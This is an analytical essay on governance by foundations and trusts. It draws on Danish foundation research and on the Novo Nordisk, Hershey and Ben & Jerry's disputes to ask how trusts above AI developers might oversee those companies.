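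For anyone designing a second board, the figures on board overlap are more useful than the index. Returns were highest, at 9.4%, where at least one but no more than a quarter of the foundation's directors sat on the company's board, which means one or two people on a board of average size. Returns averaged 4.0% where the whole foundation board sat on the company's board, and 3.5% where the boards had no members in common. Hansmann and Thomsen suspect that one or two shared directors keep the foundation informed without giving the company's people control of it.

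The groups are small, though. The companies without overlap supplied only 7% of the observations, equivalent to about eight companies, and the best-performing group was equivalent to about 17. The averages are also not adjusted for size or industry. Still, the pattern fits Fama and Jensen's account of outside trustees who depend on others for expert knowledge.

Greater distance is also associated with more frequent changes of chief executive. Companies in the sample replaced their chief executive in about 6.5% of years, and each additional index point multiplied the odds of a change by about 1.6. The association was somewhat stronger when profits were low. This pattern is consistent with distant boards being more willing to dismiss poor managers, but the data do not distinguish dismissals from retirements. Foundation-owned companies still replace managers less often than other companies do,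 according to *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018), a review of research from several countries.

### Why distance might help

One possible mechanism is that distance makes lobbying harder. Managers who want a project approved have a reason to cultivate the people who decide and to control what those people hear. They have less opportunity if the foundation's directors work elsewhere and have their own sources of information.

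Distance may also prevent shared biases. People who run a company every day can become overconfident, stick with failing projects and reinforce one another's opinions. Directors who stay out of daily management are less likely to develop these habits. Hansmann and Thomsen cite similar evidence from a study of multinationals, in which subsidiaries earned more on their investments when they were farther from the parent company and when outsiders held more of their shares.

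Neither mechanism explains why directors with low fixed pay and near-total job security would make much effort. Hansmann and Thomsen turn to identity economics, the study of how people come to adopt an organization's goals as their own. Foundation directors often told them that their job was whatever the founder had set out in the charter. A director who stands apart from the company, appoints its board and judges its results is in a position much like the founder's, and may come to act as a "virtual owner". Hansmann and Thomsen consider this the only promising explanation for the good results of foundation-owned companies in general, though their data cannot separate it from the others.

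In a secondary result, companies with a member of the founding family on the foundation's board earned about 2.5 percentage points more than others with the same score. This fits the idea because family members presumably identify with the founder, but they may also know the business better or have a family reputation to protect.

Identifying with the founder could have a different effect at an AI developer. Most of the Danish founders are long dead, so loyalty to them means loyalty to a written charter. If the founder is still the chief executive, a trustee who identifies with the founder may side with management.

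### Whether distance causes the profits

Causation could also run the other way. A profitable company can more easily list its shares, buy other businesses, and pay for outside directors and a separate office for its foundation.

Hansmann and Thomsen give two main reasons to doubt that this is the full explanation. First, the structures seem largely accidental. They often reflected the founder's family and social circle, and before this research, foundation directors had paid little attention to whether such arrangements affected profits. Second, the higher scores came before the higher profits. Hansmann and Thomsen used older records to reconstruct the index for 1998, and each additional point was associated with a return about 1.3 percentage points higher in 2003–2008. Profitability in 1998 did not predict later profitability, and companies that were more profitable in 1998 had slightly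 lower scores later on.

The 1998 test is weaker than it looks because foundations rarely change their structure, so a company's 1998 score contains much the same information as its later one. Any lasting advantage that goes with a high score, such as a strong brand or a capable founding family, would produce the same result. The finding about profits in 1998 also fits poorly with Hansmann and Thomsen's theory. If a stable structure raises profits, high-scoring companies should already have been more profitable then. Hansmann and Thomsen concede that 1998 may have been an unusual year and that an average over several years might even reverse the result.

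A stricter method, with company fixed effects, compares each company only with itself to test whether its profits rise when its score does. This removes the influence of every trait that stays constant. The estimated effect then falls from 1.1 points to 0.06, with a standard error of almost 1. The estimate is imprecise because scores hardly changed within companies over five years, so it is compatible with both an effect of 1.1 points and no effect.

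Outside investors might account for part of the relationship. Returns were highest, at 9.9%, where the foundation held between half and three-quarters of the equity. They averaged 3.7% in wholly owned companies, which supplied 58% of the observations. Investors may have pushed the partly owned companies to do better, or may have preferred to buy into companies that were already doing well.

About a third of the foundations in the sample had their own full-time chief executive. Their companies earned 2.8 percentage points less than others of similar size with the same index score, a gap larger than the estimated effect of two index points. This result is harder to reconcile with the theory, because a full-time executive might be expected to make the foundation more independent. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that an executive who deals with the company full time may come to identify with it,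 and may lead the foundation's board to do the same. This is only a correlation, but it gives some reason to doubt that a trust can secure its independence just by hiring staff.

### The foundation-owned banks

Danish banks provide an example of a holding layer that is barely separate from the company it controls. A 1988 law allowed cooperative savings associations to become listed companies. Each association donated its assets to a foundation, which set up a company to run the bank and sold a minority of the shares to investors. The law then required the bank's board to appoint a majority of the foundation's board from among its own members, even though the foundation's board was meant to supervise them.

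Six of the 17 associations that converted survived to 2009. Several banks had failed in the 2008 financial crisis after taking excessive risks. The failures caused a public scandal, and critics partly blamed the foundations' weak monitoring. In 2011 the Danish legislature, which had seen preliminary results from Hansmann and Thomsen, reversed the rule. Members of a bank's board may no longer make up a majority of the foundation's board, and the bank's chair may not chair the foundation. In 2012 a government committee took a similar view of industrial foundations in general. Its report led to a rule that they must avoid majority overlap or explain why they have it.

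The banks illustrate the danger of overlap, but without a survival rate for comparable banks, it is hard to know how bad six out of 17 is. The converted associations also had a long record of mediocre performance and no admired founder for their directors to identify with, which Hansmann and Thomsen suggest could be another reason for their poor results.

The lack of ordinary owners was probably not the main problem. Thomsen describes a study of Norwegian savings banks that had no shareholders and were governed by depositors and other stakeholders. Between 1985 and 2002 they earned 0.88% on their assets, compared with 0.32% for shareholder-owned commercial banks. They also fared better in Norway's banking crisis of 1988–1992 because they had been more cautious.

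### Whether any holding company would do

The nearest investor-owned equivalent to an industrial foundation is a holding company that exists only to control its subsidiaries. Some research finds that small conglomerates, with businesses in three industries or fewer, perform comparatively well. A layer above the operating company might therefore help whether or not it is a nonprofit.

Hansmann and Thomsen doubt this, although they have no data on comparable holding companies to test it. They think a foundation's directors feel more like owners than an ordinary holding company's directors, who earn money for investors they may never meet. A foundation's directors answer to no shareholders, and the profits go into the company's growth or to charities they help choose.

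If the study's favored explanation is right, the Danish results offer little support for holding companies in general, because that explanation depends on features specific to foundations. The study covers only foundations, and an AI founder's personal holding company may lack those features even if it has the same position on an organization chart.

### Comparisons with other owners since then

Later research makes the original puzzle a little less striking. Thomsen reports a study of all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012, including many small ones that earlier work had missed. On average, they had lower returns on assets than other companies, and their sales grew by 4.8% a year, compared with 6.7% for the others. The large ones earned more than other large companies, while the small ones earned less than other small companies. Earlier studies had concentrated on large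 companies, so they probably gave too favorable a picture of the typical foundation.

In the closest thing to a before-and-after test, also from Denmark, Kuhn and Thomsen compared companies that switched to foundation ownership with similar companies that did not. According to Thomsen, they found no significant change in performance after the switch. This weakens both the claim that foundations improve companies and the claim that they ruin them.

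A Swedish study found that 26 listed companies in which foundations held more than 20% invested about as profitably as companies with other large owners, and more profitably than those with dispersed shareholders. The German results are less favorable. Draheim and Franke found a significantly lower return on equity at foundation-owned companies than at matched firms, perhaps because the foundation-owned companies employed more people and borrowed less. Another German study, of share prices, found that investors welcomed 22 announcements that a foundation was reducing its stake but did not react significantly to 30 announcements of an increase.

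Thomsen also reports a result that bears directly on trusts above AI developers. Some Danish foundations choose their own directors, while others have directors appointed by outside bodies, as the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences does for the Carlsberg Foundation. Researchers found no difference in financial performance between the two groups, and if anything the self-appointed boards did slightly better. Outside appointment did not make these boards better at overseeing a business, though it may still protect a public mission in ways that profits don't measure.

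The most recent large comparison is more positive. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Schröder and Thomsen (2025) matched foundation-controlled listed companies around the world with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industry, using data from 2001 to 2020. They counted a foundation as in control if it was the largest owner and had at least 20% of the votes. The foundation-controlled companies' return on assets was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher, and investors valued them more highly relative to their assets.

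The advantage was larger in the life sciences, where customers find it hard to judge a product's quality. This fits an older theory that people trust nonprofits more because nobody in charge can pocket the gains from cheating them. Buyers of AI models also find it hard to judge safety, so the same reasoning might apply to them, although the study did not test this.

However, Schröder and Thomsen contradict part of the Danish index, which awards a point for a stock-market listing. Among foundation-owned companies of similar size and industry, they found that those with listed shares earned about 3.4 percentage points less than those without. They suggest that outside shareholders push companies toward short-term earnings. The samples differ, but listing had no significant effect of its own in the Danish regressions, so counting it as a feature of good foundation governance seems unwise.

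Schröder and Thomsen do not claim that foundation ownership is inherently superior, since founders with strong businesses are more likely to create foundations. They argue that this cannot be the whole explanation because the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average. But the sample covers companies still under foundation control, so it provides little evidence about those that failed or were sold. Several foundations that own businesses, including those behind Carlsberg, Lundbeck and Novo Nordisk, helped fund the research.

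### Profitability and public benefit

All the Danish results on distance concern financial performance, which suits Danish foundations because a thriving company is typically a large part of their mission. The charter of the Hempel Foundation, which Hansmann and Thomsen describe as typical, puts the continuation and development of the company "on a sound business and economic basis" first. The foundation supports charitable causes from its profits only insofar as it has achieved that aim.

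Several features of the index, if they work at all, work by making profits more visible to the foundation's directors, which would not help trustees recognize a dangerous AI model. The charitable feature was tested only for its effect on the company's profitability, and that effect was weak.

Legal scholars disagree about how much purpose these companies have. Hwang and Lund (2025) group foundation-owned companies with other businesses under self-perpetuating nonprofit boards, and argue that such structures put purpose first and may reduce agency costs by shielding managers from shareholders. Eldar and Ørberg (2025), in *Is It Really About Purpose?*, reply that companies such as Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk fit the income-generating model. The Danish profit figures fit Eldar and Ørberg's view better, because a board that replaces managers when returns are poor is doing what an ordinary investor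 would want.

Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance come closer to measuring public benefit. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* found that listed foundation-owned companies scored higher from 2003 to 2020 than others of similar size and industry, particularly on the environmental and social parts. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* puts the advantage at 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points across 28 countries. This is some evidence that foundation control is associated with more attention to people other than shareholders. However, ESG ratings rely heavily on companies' own disclosures. They also cannot show whether a foundation ever made its company give up a profitable product for the public's sake, a decision that a trust above an AI developer may face.

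## Novo Nordisk and Hershey: foundation control put to the test

Averages across 110 Danish companies show little about what happens in an open conflict. In 2025, the foundation that controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, forced out most of the company's board. In 2002, the charitable trust that controls Hershey, the American chocolate maker, tried to sell its stake, but a state attorney general stopped it. Both the foundation and the trust had enough votes to decide who ran the company.

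### Novo Nordisk's three tiers

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns an investment company, Novo Holdings, which controls two listed companies, Novo Nordisk and Novonesis. Novonesis makes enzymes and microbes for industry.

| Tier | Purpose | Who chooses the board | Stake in the tier below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Give the companies a stable basis for business and research; fund scientific, humanitarian and social causes | Sitting members choose seven directors; the group's employees elect three | 100% of Novo Holdings |
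| Novo Holdings | Earn a satisfactory return on the foundation's wealth; hold the controlling shares | The foundation | 28.05% of Novo Nordisk's capital and 77.28% of its votes |
| Novo Nordisk | Develop and sell medicines | Shareholders elect eight directors; Danish employees elect four | – |

According to Novo Nordisk, its A shares made up 24.07% of the capital but had 76.02% of the votes as of November 2024. Each A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share of the same face value. Novo Holdings owns all the A shares and some B shares. The foundation's articles forbid it to sell the A shares, so it cannot sell control of Novo Nordisk, and nobody can take over the company against the foundation's wishes.

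Most resolutions at a shareholder meeting need only a simple majority, so the foundation can choose and replace the shareholder-elected directors without anyone else's support. According to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* page, changing the company's articles requires two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the capital represented, so the foundation usually cannot do it alone. If every shareholder took part, it would need the support of investors with another 38.6% of the capital.

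A Danish foundation can hold shares in a company directly, so the foundation does not legally need Novo Holdings. One reason to have it is that a separate board can judge investments by their financial return, while the foundation's board decides what to spend the money on. The foundation awarded about 10 billion Danish kroner in 2024. Novo Holdings' *The Novo Group* puts the assets under its management at €93 billion at the end of 2025, including the controlling shares and a portfolio of other investments.

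Novo Holdings also lets the foundation be represented on Novo Nordisk's board without sending its own directors. Under the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Novo Group Governance Principles*, Novo Holdings designates two representatives for each operating company's board. Anyone who serves at more than one level may serve only at adjacent levels, so a director of Novo Holdings can sit on Novo Nordisk's board but a director of the foundation cannot. Without this middle tier, the foundation would have to send its own people or rely on outsiders.

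The foundation is deliberately tied more closely to Novo Holdings than to the operating companies. Its chair or vice chair must also be chair or vice chair of Novo Holdings, so that Novo Holdings' investments follow the foundation's priorities. The operating companies are supposed to have independent chairs and mostly independent shareholder-elected directors. The foundation's board approved these principles on 6 November 2025, during the dispute with Novo Nordisk. It had made a more general commitment in an earlier policy, *Engaged Ownership in the Novo Group Objectives and Principles*, promising to act "fully at an arm's length" from the companies' operations.

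### The 2025 boardroom dispute

Novo Nordisk launched Wegovy in 2021 and was for a time Europe's most valuable company. But it could not make enough of the drug, and American pharmacies began selling copies they had mixed themselves. Its rival Eli Lilly overtook it in the United States. Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen reported that by October 2025 Novo Nordisk's shares had lost two-thirds of their value since their 2024 peak.

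Novo Nordisk announced in May 2025 that it was parting with its chief executive, and in July it appointed an insider, Mike Doustdar, to replace him. It issued a profit warning the same day, and its shares fell by as much as 30%. In September, Doustdar announced that he would cut about 9,000 of the company's 78,400 jobs.

The foundation and the board both supported Doustdar and his plan but disagreed about the board's composition. Novo Nordisk (2025) said on 21 October that the board had proposed adding a few people with particular skills while keeping some continuity, whereas the foundation wanted a more extensive change. Chair Helge Lund, the vice chair and five independent directors decided not to stand for re-election. Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings, was the only shareholder-elected director who stayed. The four employee representatives also stayed.

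The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, explained its reasons on a conference call that day. He had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016. According to Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk telegraphs board shake-up*, he said that managers, and therefore the board, had been too slow to recognize how the American market was changing. The company had hired so many people that it had to dismiss 9,000 of them, which he called "a huge failure". He wanted directors with experience of running drug companies, who could challenge the executives more. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) also argued that the company could not wait for its regular annual meeting in March.

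Lund told shareholders that the two sides had failed to agree on either governance principles or who should sit on the board. According to Quartr's *Novo Nordisk (NOVO) EGM 2025 summary* (2026), the outgoing directors also defended their record, saying that since 2020 the company's market value had doubled, its sales had risen by 129% and its operating profit by 137%. This does not contradict Sørensen's complaint, because a board can oversee rapid growth and still react too slowly when the market turns.

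On 14 November, 24 days after the announcement, shareholders elected Sørensen as chair. Cees de Jong, the chair of Novonesis, became vice chair. The other two new directors were Stephan Engels and Britt Meelby Jensen, whom Novo Holdings (2025) had just named as its next vice chair. A fifth candidate had withdrawn, and the foundation did not replace him before the vote. That left five shareholder-elected directors, only two of them independent under the Danish code's definition, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate Governance Report 2025*.

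### Whether the foundation was monitoring or managing

There is a good case that the foundation was monitoring the company. It removed a weak board in less than a month, whereas simple agency theory predicts that foundation directors will leave such a board in place. An HSBC analyst told Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen that the foundation was behaving rather like an activist investor, and two investment managers they interviewed agreed that the old board had overseen serious mistakes in the United States. Small shareholders with the same complaint could have done little about it.

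The foundation's monitoring was arguably late, though. Sørensen had chaired the foundation since 2018, and Novo Holdings too until the shake-up. Kutay was already on Novo Nordisk's board and had served on its research and development committee since 2020, so the foundation had a representative there while the company hired too many people and lost its lead. If the old board was too slow, the foundation could also have acted sooner.

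The Novo Nordisk Foundation could also have removed the directors and proposed an independent chair to succeed Lund, as its own principles require. Instead, it suspended three of those principles and proposed its own chair. The foundation's *Novo Group Governance Principles Temporary Exceptions* explains that the need for a leader with deep experience of the group "currently outweighs the need to ensure arm's length relationship".

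That choice weakens the supervision of Sørensen. As chair of Novo Nordisk, he answers to shareholders, chiefly Novo Holdings. He gave up his seat at Novo Holdings to avoid chairing all three tiers, but he chairs the foundation's nomination committee, which proposes and approves Novo Holdings' directors. The people there who would have to confront him therefore owe their seats partly to his committee.

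The foundation has some safeguards against this. According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *FAQ*, Sørensen leaves the room when the board or the committee discusses his position. Four of the seven directors the board itself chooses are independent, and any member can propose a different chair at the annual election. The Danish Business Authority also oversees the foundation, though not its business judgment. But colleagues who have just backed a chair's plan may find it hard to admit that the plan is failing.

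Sørensen chairs both boards, a problem that a count of shared directors would miss. He is the only shareholder-elected director of Novo Nordisk who also sits on the foundation's board, and in Hansmann and Thomsen's data, an overlap of one or two people was associated with the highest returns. But their index measures how many people overlap, not their roles, and a shared director who chairs both boards is very different from one who listens and reports back.

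The change also interrupted the company's usual assessment of its directors. Novo Nordisk had surveyed its board members shortly before the November meeting. The new chair received the results, but the board drew no conclusions because most of its members were leaving. Outsiders therefore have no formal assessment of what went wrong, only the foundation's criticism and the old board's defense.

Minority shareholders could protest but not prevent any of this, because the foundation controls 77% of the votes. The head of the Danish Shareholders' Association asked for an independent chair within 18 months, while Sørensen plans to stay for two to three years. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which held 1.6% of the shares, abstained on his election in November and announced that it would do so again in March 2026. Chopping (2026), in *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*,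 reported that the fund was concerned about shareholder protection.

Some separation between the foundation and the company has since returned. After the March meeting, five of the eight shareholder-elected directors were independent, although Sørensen remained chair. The foundation's principles require it to set a time limit on any exception and review it every year. The foundation's board decides whether the exception is still needed, so the test will be whether Sørensen leaves on schedule, particularly if the company is doing badly and he can again argue that it needs his experience.

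The business has recovered somewhat. The company, called Novo since September 2026, launched a pill version of Wegovy in January 2026. Calatayud's *Novo Nordisk verkürzt Namen auf Novo* reported more than five million prescriptions by August, but also disappointing trial data for two drugs in development. In November, the company raised its 2026 forecast again. It had earlier warned that adjusted sales and operating profit could fall by up to 6%, but now expects them to change by between −2% and +2% at constant exchange rates (Morningstar, *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues*, 2026).

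The new board probably deserves little credit for this. The old board appointed Doustdar, and he announced the job cuts before it left. A pill that went on sale two months after the vote must have been in development for years. A fairer test would be decisions the new directors made that the old ones would have rejected, but there is little public evidence about those.

The dispute was also about growth and market share. Eldar and Ørberg classify Novo Nordisk as an income-generating company, whose foundation mainly wants its profits. The foundation and the outside investors wanted much the same thing, though some investors disliked the method. The case is therefore good evidence that a foundation can quickly remove a board when profits disappoint, but not that it would remove one whose profits came at the public's expense.

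### Hershey's blocked sale

The Milton Hershey School Trust exists mainly to support a school for needy children. It has held a majority of the Hershey Company's votes for nearly a century, and is one of the few American industrial foundations to survive the 1969 tax on excess business holdings. In 2002, Hershey shares made up more than half of the trust's assets, so a bad decade for the company could have seriously hurt the school.

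In July of that year, the trustees announced plans to sell their controlling stake and diversify. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, was then running for governor. He argued before the Orphans' Court, the county court that supervises charitable trusts, that any deal needed its approval. In *Enterprise Foundations*, Jones quotes a report that the company employed about 6,200 people in its home town, which Fisher said a sale could devastate. The court granted a preliminary injunction, and the trustees abandoned the sale shortly after.

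Fisher argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. If so, trustees who sell a company to raise money for a school must also consider the workers who might lose their jobs. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* argues that Fisher and the courts got basic trust law backward, since Milton Hershey had meant his fortune to serve the school's orphans first and had himself considered selling the company more than once. It accepts that a trustee could reasonably have favored or opposed the sale.

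### What the blocked sale cost

*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Sitkoff and Klick, 2008) uses an event study of the episode to estimate what the trust's control cost. An event study measures how much investors think a piece of news is worth. Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the plan and fell to $65.00 after the trustees gave up. These raw changes are not enough for the estimate, because share prices also move every day for reasons unrelated to the company.

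A standard event study first looks at a period before the news and estimates how the shares normally move with the market. It then subtracts the return that this pattern predicts from the return that investors actually received:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Suppose a company's shares usually move half as much as the market. If the market falls by 2% on the day of an announcement, the expected return is −1%. If the shares rise by 24%, the abnormal return is the difference, 25%. The researcher checks whether this is too large to be ordinary daily noise. If the news took several days to come out, they add up the abnormal returns over those days.

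Hershey's abnormal return was more than 25% when the trustees announced the planned sale and nearly −12% when they canceled it. The second figure is smaller partly because the price had already slipped before the cancellation, presumably because investors lost confidence in the sale once Fisher opposed it. The total fall, from $78.30 to $65.00, was 17%.

Multiplying an abnormal return by a company's market value gives the gain or loss in dollars. Sitkoff and Klick estimated that blocking the sale destroyed roughly $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth and preserved agency costs of roughly $850 million in the trust. The $850 million is about 31% of the $2.7 billion, close to the trust's share of Hershey's equity, so it appears to be the trust's part of the same loss. Adding the two would count it twice. Most of the $2.7 billion loss fell on other shareholders, although the Capital Research Center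 describes it as the school's.

Sitkoff and Klick inferred that if investors valued Hershey much more highly when they expected a new owner, the trust's control must have been holding its value down. On this reading, the difference in value is an agency cost because the trustees were keeping an asset worth more to others, at the expense of the children they served.

That inference is questionable. A buyer may pay a premium because it can close duplicate factories, because it can charge higher prices after buying a competitor, or because it is overconfident. Shareholders gain in each case, but only some of the gain reflects poor management under the trust. If part of the premium would have come from cutting jobs in the town, that part was a transfer from workers to shareholders. The estimate could also be too low, because investors cannot have been certain in July that the sale would go through.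 The price therefore probably rose by less than the gain they expected from a completed deal.

Hansmann and Thomsen reply that the study rests on a single event, and that Hershey did well over a longer period. One sale can show what investors thought of Hershey that summer, but it supports only limited conclusions about trusts in general, because Hershey may have been unusually attractive to buyers, or its trustees unusually passive.

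The longer record is less decisive. Hershey clearly did not decline under the trust, and in 2016 its board turned down a $23 billion offer from the food company Mondelez. But a company can do well and still be worth less than it would have been under another owner. Hershey's success also does not mean that the trustees were wrong to want to diversify, because a sensible decision to reduce risk often looks unnecessary afterwards. Long-run returns reflect cocoa prices, rivals' mistakes and many other factors besides ownership, which is why event studies use short windows.

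The study is probably good evidence that the injunction cost shareholders a lot of money, but weaker evidence about how badly the trust had governed. It also does not estimate the value of what Fisher said he was protecting. Dividing $2.7 billion by the 6,200 local jobs gives about $435,000 per job. That would be an expensive way to save jobs even if a buyer had eliminated all of them, though the figure leaves out the damage to the town's other businesses.

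### Who disciplined the foundation and the trust

At Hershey, the trustees were trying to end the arrangement that Sitkoff and Klick regarded as costly. Attorney General Fisher, who had interests of his own, stopped them. Nobody can prove that he acted for electoral reasons, but the company's workers were voters, unlike the school's future pupils. If the children are the principal, the agency cost moved from the trustees to the official who supervised them. Sitkoff and Klick similarly treated the case as evidence of shortcomings in how attorneys general supervise charities.

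If the principal includes the town, however, Fisher acted as a public official should by stopping a charity from ignoring the people its decision would harm. The reduce-or-relocate test cannot settle this disagreement, because no one can calculate a loss without first deciding who the principal is. That decision would be even harder for an AI developer whose mission is to benefit "humanity", since nearly any group could claim that the trustees should have put it first.

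The beneficiaries had little say. An association of the school's former pupils tried to challenge the trust in court, but the judges held that it had no standing, however sincere its concern, and refused to let graduates act as a "shadow board". That left the attorney general as the main outside check on the trustees.

Novo Nordisk's case has almost the opposite weakness. The foundation disciplined the company's directors and meant to benefit shareholders and, through dividends, its own grant recipients. No outsider overruled the foundation, and it is hard to see who could have. Investors could sell or abstain, but they could not outvote it. The Danish regulator had no obvious reason to intervene in an election that followed the rules. The main protection against a mistake by Sørensen is the judgment of the board he chairs.

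Novo's foundation also never had the option of selling control, because Novo's articles rule it out. Hershey's trustees could at least propose a sale, and the jump in the share price gave them an outside estimate of what keeping control was costing. Novo's foundation may learn from the share price that something is wrong, but no bidder can make an offer to show that it would do better. If the foundation is dissatisfied, it has to intervene in the company, which makes it harder to keep its distance.

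Jones discusses a newspaper article that treats Hershey as the closest American precedent for OpenAI, which is also controlled by a charity that an attorney general supervises. The comparison is useful, but a sale is unusually easy for an official to challenge because trustees have to announce it, it takes months to complete, and a court can block it. If a foundation quietly allowed an AI developer to shorten its safety tests, an attorney general might not hear about it until after the model's release.

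## Ben and Jerry's: an independent board inside Unilever

Hershey's trustees and Novo Nordisk's foundation need their companies to make money, but the job of the board at Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice-cream maker, could require giving up money. From 2000 the company's only shareholder was the consumer-goods group Unilever, which had not chosen most of the directors and had agreed not to remove them. The board sat inside the operating company and held no shares, so it was not quite a holding layer. But Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call it the only earlier case of the arrangement now found at OpenAI and Anthropic, in which self-appointed people can overrule investors for the sake of a mission.

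### The 2000 agreement

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and kept control through dual-class shares after it went public in 1984. By 1999 the shares had lost almost half their peak value, which attracted buyers. Unilever offered $43.60 a share, or $326 million, according to *Unilever's Ben & Jerry's Buyout Keeps Activism Intact* (Clark, 2000). In the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the independent directors told a court that Unilever had asked its lawyers for a governance structure that would set its bid apart.

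The merger agreement and the related documents divided power as follows.

| Matter | Independent board | Unilever |
|---|---|---|
| Board seats | Nine of 11, filled by directors who choose their own successors | Two, including the chief executive's |
| Social mission | Primary responsibility for preserving and enhancing it | Its chief executive works with the board to build it into the business |
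| Brand | May block new products, changes to product standards, marketing and trademark licenses that it reasonably judges to be out of keeping with the brand | Its chief executive makes these decisions unless the board blocks them |
| Chief executive | Unilever must consult a board committee in good faith | Appoints, pays and removes |
| Philanthropy | Divides up the yearly contributions | Funds them, for at least the first ten years |
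| Finance, operations and everything else | None | Primary responsibility |

All employees reported, directly or indirectly, to the chief executive. The board could forbid a marketing campaign, but it had no staff of its own to publish a statement that Unilever disliked.

The agreement was less clear about enforcement. Ben & Jerry's was a party and could ask a court to stop a breach, but the independent board was not a party. So if Unilever broke its promises, the injured party was a company it owned, run by a chief executive it had appointed. Unilever has argued that only it or that chief executive can sue in the company's name. The directors reply that this would require Unilever to sue itself, which would make the promises worthless.

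For two decades nobody had to settle the point. The board says it stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008. It also resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that ruled out genetically modified ones. The directors sometimes considered suing, but the disputes stayed private.

### The Israeli license

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had held a license since the late 1980s to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in occupied Palestinian territory. Zinger could hardly comply, because Israeli law forbids sellers from refusing customers based on where they live.

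On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the agreement with its Israeli licensee when it expired at the end of 2022, but would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added the statement about staying against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC News that Unilever had violated the acquisition agreement.

More than 30 American states had laws against doing business with, or investing in, companies that boycott Israel. At least six of them ordered their pension funds, including a New York fund with $111 million of Unilever stock, to sell their Unilever securities. Zinger sued, as did customers in Israel and a group of Unilever's investors. According to Legal Newsline, a judge dismissed the investors' case because they had not shown that Unilever's executives knew their public statements were inaccurate. Nelson Peltz, an activist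 investor who had urged Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott, joined Unilever's board in July 2022.

By then Unilever had settled with Zinger by giving him the Israeli business outright. He received the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones, but not the English trademarks, and he no longer depended on having a license renewed. The independent directors sued in July 2022 and settled in December. Unilever promised to respect their authority and to pay $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It also agreed to support Palestinian almond farmers, and a later amendment set the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years.

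### The chief executive, the spin-off and the court ruling

The settlement soon led to new disputes. Unilever rejected the first groups that Mittal chose, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found its refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked four statements about Gaza, the first of which called for a ceasefire. They later added a claim that it had blocked a post about Donald Trump's inauguration. Unilever denies censoring the company.

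The directors of Ben & Jerry's allege that Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice-cream division, told the chief executive, Dave Stever, in February 2024 to fix his board: "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." In March 2025, Unilever told the board it intended to replace Stever and gave it four days to respond. The directors say this was not the good-faith consultation that the agreement requires. Unilever says Stever resigned voluntarily. Even on Unilever's account, the board had no power to keep a chief executive who cooperated with it.

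In December 2025, Unilever separated its ice-cream brands into a new listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, and kept a 19.9% stake. Within days, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to add a retroactive nine-year term limit, which disqualified Mittal and two other directors. Others resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January 2026, six of the eight directors had left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), and the two who remained had ties to the parent company.

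Under the merger agreement, Unilever and its successors can remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors ask for it in writing, which they had not done. Magnum responded that the directors had become "ineligible", according to ConfectioneryNews's *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026).

The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that had received more than $68 million under the agreement, joined the lawsuit in March 2026. Unilever had stopped its funding in June 2025, saying the trustees were resisting an audit.

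On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. Stempel reported in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* that Castel found the agreement's "plain meaning" gave neither the directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf. The directors may still sue in their own names over the missed settlement payments and challenge the new eligibility rules. Under this ruling, only the owner's appointees can ask a court to enforce most of Unilever's promises about the mission.

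In September 2026, Magnum accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" behavior, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) rejects such charges, partly because the accusers specified neither the comments nor the people who heard them. Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation.

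### Fried and Reiter's case against mission guardians

Fried and Reiter use this history to argue against *mission guardians*, people not chosen by investors who can override them for the sake of the mission. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes.

Fried and Reiter argue that a conflict is built into a company that sells equity to people who want a financial return but lets others decide how much of that return to give up. Founders choose this structure because they doubt that directors appointed by investors will protect society. But society cannot appoint, pay or dismiss the people who make that decision, so Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". The company also cannot reward them for a benefit that nobody can measure.

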